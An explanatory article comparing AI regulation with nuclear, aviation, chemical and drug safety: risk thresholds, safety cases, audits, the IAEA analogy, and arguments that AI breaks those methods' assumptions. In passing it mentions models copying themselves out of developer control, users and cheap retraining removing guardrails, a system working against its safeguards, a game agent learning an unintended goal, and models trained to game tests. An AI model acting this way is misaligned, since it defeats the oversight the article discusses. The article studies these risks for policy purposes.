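# Comparing AI with other dangerous technologies: warning systems, emergency shutdown and whether defenders keep pace

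## What is being compared, and how the comparisons began

Nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and medicines can all kill many people. Most countries use all four anyway, with warning systems, emergency stops and regulators that took decades to develop. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and AI companies have repeatedly proposed governing artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, usually with nuclear technology as the model. Others think the comparison is misleading, some because they think AI is harder to control than a reactor and some because they find it less alarming.

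### Four industries

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. If the reaction gets out of control, or the core loses its cooling, radioactive material can spread over a whole region. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the Soviet authorities moved more than 100,000 people from their homes. In the United States, nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

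An air crash kills hundreds of people at most. The worst accident so far, a 1977 runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife, killed 583. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each American aircraft design and licenses the pilots and airlines.

Chemical plants store toxic and explosive substances, often close to towns. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. No single American agency licenses chemical plants the way the NRC licenses reactors. One federal agency sets safety rules to protect workers, and another sets rules to protect the plants' neighbours.

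A dangerous medicine harms patients one at a time, which can make the pattern hard to see. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, caused malformed limbs in thousands of babies before its maker withdrew it in 1961. American companies must now show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from trials before selling a new drug.

### The vocabulary of safety

Engineers in these industries share a set of terms, most of which a gas cooker can illustrate. The gas is the *hazard*, something that can cause harm. The *risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a leak in a block of flats is a greater risk than the same leak in an empty shed. A *barrier* is any device, rule or person between the hazard and the harm, such as the valve on the burner, a gas detector on the wall, or the cook's habit of checking the knobs. Several barriers in series make *defence in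 depth*, which protects the household even if the cook forgets. Defence in depth is weaker than it looks when one event can disable several barriers at once. This is called a *common-cause failure*, and it happens when a gas detector and a smoke alarm both stop working because the fuse they share has blown.

The cooker's *safe state*, the condition in which it can stay without further harm, is off. Many burners shut off automatically. The flame warms a sensor that generates a small current, which holds the gas valve open. If a draught blows out the flame, the current stops and a spring shuts the valve. This design is *fail-safe*, because a fault or loss of power moves the system to its safe state. Some machines can't reach a safe state as easily. An airliner that loses its engines at cruising height, for example, still has to land.

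An *alarm* is a signal for a person to act, and a *trip* is an automatic stop that needs no human decision. A gas detector's beeping helps only if someone is home to hear it, whereas a spring valve shuts off the gas even in an empty house. The rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor's chain reaction is called a *scram*.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The owner of a fairground ride might use load calculations, test runs and inspection records to argue that the ride is safe for adults in winds below a certain speed. The argument would not cover small children or stronger winds.

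### What an AI system is

In these debates, "AI" mostly means large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman (2023), chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. Given a request, a model predicts a likely response word by word, using patterns in the data it was trained on.

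Training produces a large set of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft, and customers sent requests over the internet. Altman wrote that this arrangement allows the company to monitor for misuse and act on it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this ability, because other people can then run copies on their own machines.

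A model becomes an *agent* when software connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and lets it take one step after another towards a goal. The AI researcher Gary Marcus described an early case at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). A few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, an outsider built Auto-GPT, free software that gave AI systems access to source code and the internet. Marcus said it frightened him, and that an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product.

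*Misuse* is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by writing malicious software. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues something its developer or operator did not intend. Altman made roughly this distinction in his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, when he asked governments to regulate both "malevolent humans" and the "accident" case, in which a superhuman system acts unpredictably.

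### How the comparison spread

In that 2015 post, Altman already used a nuclear precedent to show that a state may restrict private research when it endangers many lives. He cited SILEX, a privately developed laser method of enriching uranium that the American government classified. He also called for a new agency and suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers cut off from any network.

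The comparison reached a wide public within two weeks in May 2023. When Altman testified on 16 May, Senator Dick Durbin asked him how an international body could gain authority over AI. Altman answered, "We've done it before with the IAEA." The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses for concrete rules. Altman proposed a domestic agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

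The U.S. Senate record shows that the other witnesses favored different approaches to regulation. Marcus leaned towards an FDA-style safety review before wide release, in which the developer makes a safety case and explains why the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and wanted existing regulators to deal with particular high-risk uses.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international half of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any yet built, would probably need "something like an IAEA" with power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this feasible.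 Under their proposal, companies could still build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; no leader of Meta had signed. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The statement does not explain how extinction would come about or propose a safeguard,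 so it is weak support for any particular agency.

Altman's proposals have since shifted. In 2025 he warned that too tight an approach could hold the United States back in the AI race (Daily Sabah, *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says*, 2026). By February 2026 he was again saying, this time at a summit in New Delhi, that the world may need something like the IAEA (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July he called for a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with nations and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). On 30 November he and Brockman urged AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,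 2026).

### What scholars have done with the nuclear analogy

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology now has its own scholarly literature, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works from it. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties to cover military AI.

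The 43 fall into four problem areas. Some date from the early years of nuclear technology and mostly offer warnings. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later penetrated the wartime bomb project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that nobody should put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because secrecy would not preserve a lead long enough to do the work. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

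Works on international security borrow from deterrence theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attack on AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance. In the literature on international institutions, the IAEA is the most popular model and also the most criticised, because inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than software. Domestic safety regulation is the newest area, and Hatz considers it quite an optimistic one. Researchers in this area study how reactors, aircraft, medicines and finance are regulated, and recommend borrowing incident reports, outside audits, liability rules and the duty to show that risks stay below a set threshold.

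Hatz found that much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology does not depend on the two being alike, though critics of the analogy usually object that they differ too much. Scholars use deterrence theory to describe exactly how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. They also learn what to avoid from nuclear policies that failed, or that succeeded but could not work for software. Statesmen once seriously discussed placing atomic energy under international control, which makes equally bold proposals for AI easier to raise.

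This finding is about how scholars use the analogy, and the selection favoured it by excluding any author who studied nuclear history and drew no advice for AI. The finding also does not help someone who wants to copy a safeguard outright. A warning or a vocabulary can still be useful when two technologies differ greatly, but copying a policy directly requires them to be closely similar, as Hatz accepts.

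### Weapons and power plants

Speakers often group precedents that work on different principles. A speaker at the UN Security Council, quoted by UN News (2025), cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety in one sentence. "Nuclear" also covers two different cases. Senator Lindsey Graham separated them at the 2023 hearing, saying that the atom bomb has put a cloud over humanity, whereas anyone building a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the NRC and must follow its rules.

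A nuclear bomb does harm when it works as designed, so safeguards focus on people and states, by keeping the material scarce, inspecting sites and deterring attack. A nuclear power plant does harm when it fails. Its operator wants to prevent that too, so safeguards focus on the machine and the organisation that runs it. For AI, the history of weapons is mainly relevant to misuse and the spread of model weights, and the history of power plants to accidents. Misalignment fits neither case well. Like a plant operator, the developer wants to prevent the harm, but the system itself might work against the safeguards, as an enemy would.

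Sam Altman's proposals mix two kinds of nuclear oversight. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civil nuclear material does not end up in weapons, while national regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. An agency that tests AI systems against safety standards would be closer to an international NRC than to the IAEA.

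Scholars disagree about how cleanly peaceful nuclear technology can be separated from military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the lines are hard. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow power stations and forbid those two activities. AI models have no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this oversimplifies the nuclear case. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on opposing views of where the line lay, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. Her history is a good reason to keep trying to draw lines for AI, but the nuclear negotiators had enrichment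 levels and reactor types to argue over, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

Röhrlich also points out that the IAEA had purposes beyond safety. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the agency's creation, offered to share civilian technology while limiting the spread of weapons. It also served to legitimise a risky technology and to shape the new world order. Altman's 2026 forum is broadly similar, offering access to those who follow the rules.

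### A test for any comparison

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, but a government cannot use such a tally to determine whether inspections would work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes the two technologies as alike in their consequences rather than their physics, yet many nuclear safeguards depend on the physics. It is more useful to identify the feature that made a particular safeguard work, and then ask whether AI has it, than to compare the technologies in general.

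Control of bomb material, for example, works because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes equipment that few states have and that others can detect. AI is partly similar because training an advanced model takes specialised chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, by Klyman and Piliero's figures. However, Hatz, citing work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, reports that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that published model weights, which anyone can copy, have no direct nuclear parallel. The safeguard might therefore work for the training of new models but fail for models already in circulation.

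The comparison with permissive action links, the code locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, also passes the test only in part. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer when the other's weapons had locks. Rival AI powers could have the same motive to share safety methods. But a lock is useful only if it is hard to take off, and Klyman and Piliero note that a little further training easily and cheaply removes the common guardrails from an AI model.

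People draw three different conclusions from the record of dangerous technologies. Some think AI can be made acceptably safe with the methods that worked for reactors, aircraft and medicines, including numerical targets for risk. Others think AI does not meet the conditions those methods depend on, so copying them would give false comfort. A third group thinks special alarm about AI is misplaced, because people already live with hazards of this kind and general resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover) would help whatever the source.

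## The view that AI can be made safe as reactors, aircraft and medicines were

The first group wants AI companies to be regulated as their own comparison implies. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of critical software, argued for this in a TIME essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023). She wrote that if companies keep likening AI to nuclear hazards, they must "take the analogy to completion", meaning they must accept strict rules like those that already cover every component of a nuclear plant.

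Khlaaf argues that small failures can compound into large ones. Regulators rigorously control uranium, software and concrete for this reason, although none of them can cause a nuclear catastrophe alone. She also cites the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, which she traces to a tiny software bug. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot stop its current models from discriminating, or from making cyberattacks cheaper, has no technical basis for controlling anything more dangerous. Khlaaf also accuses the industry of inconsistency. Altman proposed licences for future systems, but said that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate and that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk.

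The compounding argument is convincing where present and future harms share a mechanism. If users can talk a model out of its refusals today, its developer has a poor foundation for making a more capable one safe. The argument is weaker where the mechanisms differ. A company could remove all bias from a hiring tool without learning whether the same model would help someone make a toxin.

Khlaaf sees no scientific basis for predicting when, or whether, AI will reach human-level generality, and she thinks talk of extinction has distracted regulators. The engineering view therefore does not depend on the most alarming forecasts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also argues from present uses. As more businesses and public services build on the same few models, a fault in one model can spread into all of them, as a fault in the electricity supply would. The institute's *Mission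 critical* (2023) therefore looks to the regulation of medicines, transport, food and energy, while conceding that AI has "no perfect analogue". The institute also thinks regulation helps innovation, because people use products more readily when they have reason to think them safe.

### The method these industries share

Nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation manage risk in much the same way. Behrens and Özcan compared the four industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study for the International Center for Future Generations, because all four can harm the public and have mature systems for preventing that harm.

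First, a government agency decides how much risk is tolerable, which is partly a political choice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, compiled the risks people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents, and used them as a benchmark for nuclear plants. A limit of zero would mean having no nuclear plants.

The developer or operator then has to prove that its product stays within the limit. In Britain, a nuclear operator submits a safety case that sets out the hazards and shows that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The operator can leave a risk in place only if it shows that reducing the risk further would cost far too much for the safety gained. The United States and France rely more on numerical limits. Under either system, a regulator that doubts the evidence does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous.

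Outsiders check the evidence before the regulator grants a licence, and they keep checking afterwards. National authorities audit airlines repeatedly, and drug companies must report side effects for as long as they sell a medicine. If Britain's nuclear regulator finds that a plant exceeds the acceptable risk, it can revoke the licence. The plant then stays shut until the operator has made improvements and the regulator has approved a new safety case.

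Behrens and Özcan describe AI as an "inversion" of this practice, because the companies were setting their own limits and deciding how to measure them. As a result, the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by October 2024 differed on how to handle a model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to halt development and release of such a model, whereas OpenAI promised to halt release but might carry on developing it. An outside group that tested OpenAI's o1 model had too little time to finish its work.

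The inversion is now only partial. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. This requirement does not itself set a tolerable level of risk. The International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* proposes that governments agree on such levels internationally and set up national AI regulators to apply them.

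### How a target becomes a design

Aviation has the best-known safety target. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The usual figure is less than once in a billion flight hours.

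The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the billion comes from. The calculation assumes that all of an aircraft's systems together may cause at most one fatal accident in 10 million hours. It also assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. The target is only approximate because the 100 is a round number.

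No manufacturer could demonstrate this by test flying, because a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 110,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, one computer falls far short of the target. Two computers that fail independently would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, so the designer fits a second one to meet the target.

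The FAA requires more than multiplying the probabilities of failure. Manufacturers must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so if two computers failed because of the same programming error, that would count as a single failure.

Reactor safety is usually measured by how often an accident would damage the core. Behrens and Özcan give the limit as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the American limit would average one damaged core a century. A damaged core need not harm the public, because a containment building surrounds it. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives an objective of 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early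 release of radioactive material.

People often overestimate the legal force of these figures. In a policy paper, the NRC describes the core damage figure as a subsidiary goal and says that safety goals are for general guidance, not specific licensing decisions. Behrens and Özcan also give 1 in a million as the American limit for a large release, but the NRC (1998) says it had proposed that figure only for further study.

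A simplified example shows how engineers compare a design with such a target. Suppose the main cooling pump at an imaginary plant fails 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. A first backup pump fails to start 1 time in 10, and so does a second. If both fail, an emergency water tank floods the core, but its valve sticks 1 time in 100. The core is damaged only if everything fails, so the engineer multiplies:

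0.1 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 a year

Now suppose that both backup pumps draw power from one cable, and that a fault in this cable is the reason they fail. Whenever one pump fails, the other fails too, and the pair is worth only one barrier:

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year

The plant has the same equipment as before, but its risk is now ten times the French figure, which it would have only just met with independent pumps. The engineer could run a second cable by another route, or fit a valve that sticks only 1 time in 1,000. In a real plant, many other faults can also damage the core, and their frequencies add up, so each fault must stay below only part of the total allowance.

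An assessment like this includes only the faults that somebody has thought of. According to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), the first full attempt, a 1975 American reactor study known as WASH-1400, relied on uncertain equipment data and left out causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979 but kept developing the approach. Supporters of the engineering view can fairly point out that the nuclear industry did not begin with good numbers either. However, reactors had parts such as pumps and valves, and engineers can count how often those fail.

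### Medicines and approval before release

Drug regulators often have to decide whether to approve a product without knowing how it works. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. A drug has no equivalent of the pump and the valve, so regulators rely on trials. After laboratory and animal tests, the company gives the drug to some patients, gives others a placebo or an existing treatment, and compares the results. An independent committee may stop the trial early if the drug is clearly doing harm.

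Medicines are also held to a different standard from aircraft. Behrens and Özcan note that American, Danish and Japanese regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefits to patients, whereas an aircraft must meet a fixed limit. Regulators can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

Trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians get this upper limit, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of patients. At that rate, about a thousand in a million users would have the reaction. This is why companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and why a regulator may change its mind about a drug already on sale.

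Like medicines, AI models have to be tested, because developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from its weights. Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-style review to the Senate. In The Hill's *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, campaigners for slower AI development similarly asked that developers prove their systems safe before release, as makers of drugs, cars and aeroplanes must.

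Testing gives less assurance about AI than about medicines. Suppose a company sends its model a million test requests and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day for a service that handles a billion daily requests. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Unlike patients, who do not look for a dose that will make a drug harmful, some users of an AI system look for requests that will defeat its safeguards.

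Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers and evaluators to study whether keeping the test questions secret would help. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to check. Still, an AI regulator that wanted trials as informative as those for drugs would probably have to write its own tests and keep changing them.

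Supporters of the engineering view disagree about what a regulator should approve. Altman and Marcus would have it approve the model itself. Khlaaf opposes any general licence for AI. AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, she says, so a licence broad enough to cover them would impede all computing and favour a few privileged companies. She would apply nuclear-grade rules to high-risk uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues that many risks come from how a system works in a particular setting rather than from the underlying model's capabilities. Regulating by use suits a system in a benefits office or a hospital better than a general chatbot, whose maker does not know what users will ask.

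### The objection: no failure rates and no fixed design

The barrier calculation needs a number for how often each barrier fails, and AI developers do not have one. Khlaaf herself describes this problem in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), so it is not merely an industry excuse. Hardware parts fail at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and it keeps failing under the same conditions until someone corrects the design.

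AI models are harder still, because developers design the learning process but do not directly design what the model learns. Khlaaf adds that many methods engineers use to gain confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about the code, do not carry over to machine learning. Developers also cannot assume that two AI filters are independent. If both learned from similar data, they may miss the same request, just as the two pumps on one cable can fail together.

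Participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also warned that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit. One caps the risk directly. For example, a system must not raise the likelihood of a cybercrime of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. The other names a capability that the system must not have without further safeguards. They consider the cap on risk more principled, but a tester can at least look for a capability.

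The design of an AI system also keeps changing. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval to alter a certified design, but AI companies adjust their models and the software around them all the time, and users find new uses for them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Managing without the numbers

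Aviation regulators already oversee systems for which the usual calculation of failure probability does not work. The FAA does not require that calculation for some evacuation equipment, because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. For complex electronics and software, it expects manufacturers to follow a disciplined process of specifying, building and checking, which it calls development assurance. It also says that numerical analysis should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

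So the lack of a failure rate does not by itself rule out safety engineering for AI. But development assurance works because a careful process produces predictable software. Khlaaf doubts that this holds for a trained model, because its behaviour depends heavily on its data. She wants checks on where the data came from as well as on the code.

A safety case can include evidence that does not reduce to a number. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend safety cases for both companies' own decisions and government regulation. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), sectors such as nuclear power and defence have used them for six decades. A developer might argue, for example, that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, citing tests in which biologists tried to get such help and evidence that its filters block requests for it.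 A reviewer could then ask whether the biologists tried hard enough, or whether the filters work in every language. The reviewer would have much less to challenge if the developer said only that the model had passed its safety tests.

The format cannot make up for missing knowledge, though. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), written from the perspective of critical-systems engineering, warns that AI developers draw system boundaries too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. It also finds that their methods lack the theory needed to predict how a model will behave. A well-organized argument without that theory could be worse than no argument if it persuades a regulator to stop asking questions.

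Formal compliance hid danger in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, according to research cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). Organisations followed their procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to document how they weigh risks and who makes the decisions. Their model is the aviation software standard DO-178C, which requires records that outside authorities can audit, kept throughout a program's life.

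Outside auditors could test whether a safety case is true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a willing company cannot now get an audit that would convince a sceptic.

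Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, so that findings stay current. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest. They also want safeguards against conflicts of interest, since an auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient.

Courts may put pressure on companies even where no regulator does. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat that put to sea without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo, so common practice was no defence. An AI company that skipped an affordable safety check could face the same argument. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a company could not pay for a large enough disaster. The United States dealt with a version of this problem in 1957, when the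 Price-Anderson Act capped the nuclear industry's liability, and so the compensation it would owe, at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does nothing to limit the harm.

Khlaaf's own answer is to restrict how AI is used. Developers of self-driving cars define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers similarly define the tasks, users and settings for each application, and assess the risk within those limits. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than every possible vehicle at once.

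This is the most practical of the replies. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes can list the likely errors, have a doctor check the summaries and measure how often they are wrong. After a few months, it would have something close to the failure rate that is missing according to the objection. The same approach is much harder to apply to a product sold for almost any purpose. A limit on customers' use also wouldn't cover use inside the AI company, where staff may be running the newest model before anyone outside has seen it. Brundage and colleagues therefore include internal use in their proposed audits.

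### Looser nuclear rules to power AI

Demand for AI is helping to weaken the nuclear power rules that reformers propose as a model for AI. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt, and nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. Governments and companies have responded by trying to speed up approval.

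In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Guerra and Khlaaf object in particular to the pressure on two principles of radiation protection: the assumption that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and the duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They say that critics of these principles have no well-tested replacement, and that regulators are losing independence in the name of an AI race. Some AI companies also invest in the nuclear firms that would supply them with power, so they have a stake in quick approval.

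Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models draft the licensing documents, citing projects that involve Microsoft, the reactor builder Westinghouse and Idaho National Laboratory. Supporters expect the models to produce drafts faster, with engineers reviewing them afterwards. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that a tiny mistake in a licensing document can have serious consequences, and that engineers come to understand a plant by working out why it is safe. Better models would address the concern about mistakes, but an engineer who only reviews a fluent draft may still never do the reasoning that the document is meant to record.

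Both authors support nuclear energy. In remarks published in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra said "it's safe because we make it safe", and credited the time the industry spends on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. Their report identifies no accident caused by the faster approvals, but a mistake would be slow to show up in accident records. If the new rules made core damage ten times as likely, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors would still average ten years between damaged cores.

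## The view that AI breaks the conditions on which those methods rest

The second group agrees that safety engineering works for reactors and aircraft, but thinks it depends on conditions that AI does not meet. Engineers understood the physics of a reactor, and the reactor did not work against its safeguards. The industries survived their first disasters and learned from them. Designers also knew what each machine was for, so they could list most of the ways it might fail. Some people who hold this view want to stop the most advanced AI research, while others want to rebuild the old methods for AI.

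Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, take the most pessimistic position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and they propose an international treaty to stop research that could lead to it.

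### Probes, reactors and computer security

The tenth chapter of the book, "A Cursed Problem", is about *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to three unforgiving kinds of engineering, including space probes and computer security. A space probe's defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Computer security has to withstand opponents who look for the one odd case the designers overlooked, and a superintelligence could itself be the opponent.

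The third comparison is with nuclear reactors. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw four "curses" from the Chernobyl accident: a reaction can speed up faster than operators can respond, the margin between a steady reaction and a runaway one is narrow, growth feeds on itself, and a complicated machine behaves in ways its designers did not expect. They think AI has all four problems and that its developers don't take them seriously. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes them as writing that a plan such as having AI solve the alignment problem is "not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem".

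Critics object to any argument from comparison. In an essay on unfalsifiable doom, the AI start-up Mechanize Work complains that nearly every chapter of the book it criticizes opens with an allegory or is itself a story, where a reader would expect evidence. Kraus points out that comparisons can also be reassuring. Nuclear weapons were developed from explosives, which were always lethal, whereas the precursors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

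Neural networks also tolerate structural changes better than rockets do. *IABIED Book Review* points out that swapping a fuel tank for a stabilising fin would make a rocket fail at once. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often makes little difference. This is good evidence that AI models are not fragile in the way rockets are, but a model that keeps working after damage could also keep pursuing the wrong goal.

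### How well engineers understand the machine

In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes exactly one more on average, the power stays level. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fuel emerge late, some by many seconds, which gives operators and control systems time to adjust. If each split causes more than about 1.0065 others, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and it grows far too quickly for a person to stop.

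Knowing the physics of reactors let designers build in protection. In most power reactors, the reaction depends on the cooling water to slow the neutrons down, so it weakens if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, steam in the core strengthened the reaction instead. Engineers could explain the difference and avoid the dangerous design.

AI developers have no equivalent number or design rule. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler writes that nuclear scientists know the exact rate at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted", because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights.

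Some AI developers agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers publish work on the inner workings of models, called it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that traditional safety cases, such as those nuclear operators write, depend on predictability. Such cases assume that the same input produces the same output, that engineers understand each component, and that they can show the system behaves as specified. AI developers have no full specification to check a model against, because they discover many of its abilities only after training.

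Testing can't fully replace that understanding. In a 2022 experiment described in *IABIED Book Review*, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. It had passed every earlier test while learning something other than what the researchers meant to teach.

Medicines such as aspirin are an obvious counterexample to the claim that such ignorance is unprecedented. The comparison works well for a product with a narrow use and a stable design. It is weaker for AI in general, because a drug trial is useful only if the drug sold is the same as the one tested and people take it in roughly the same way.

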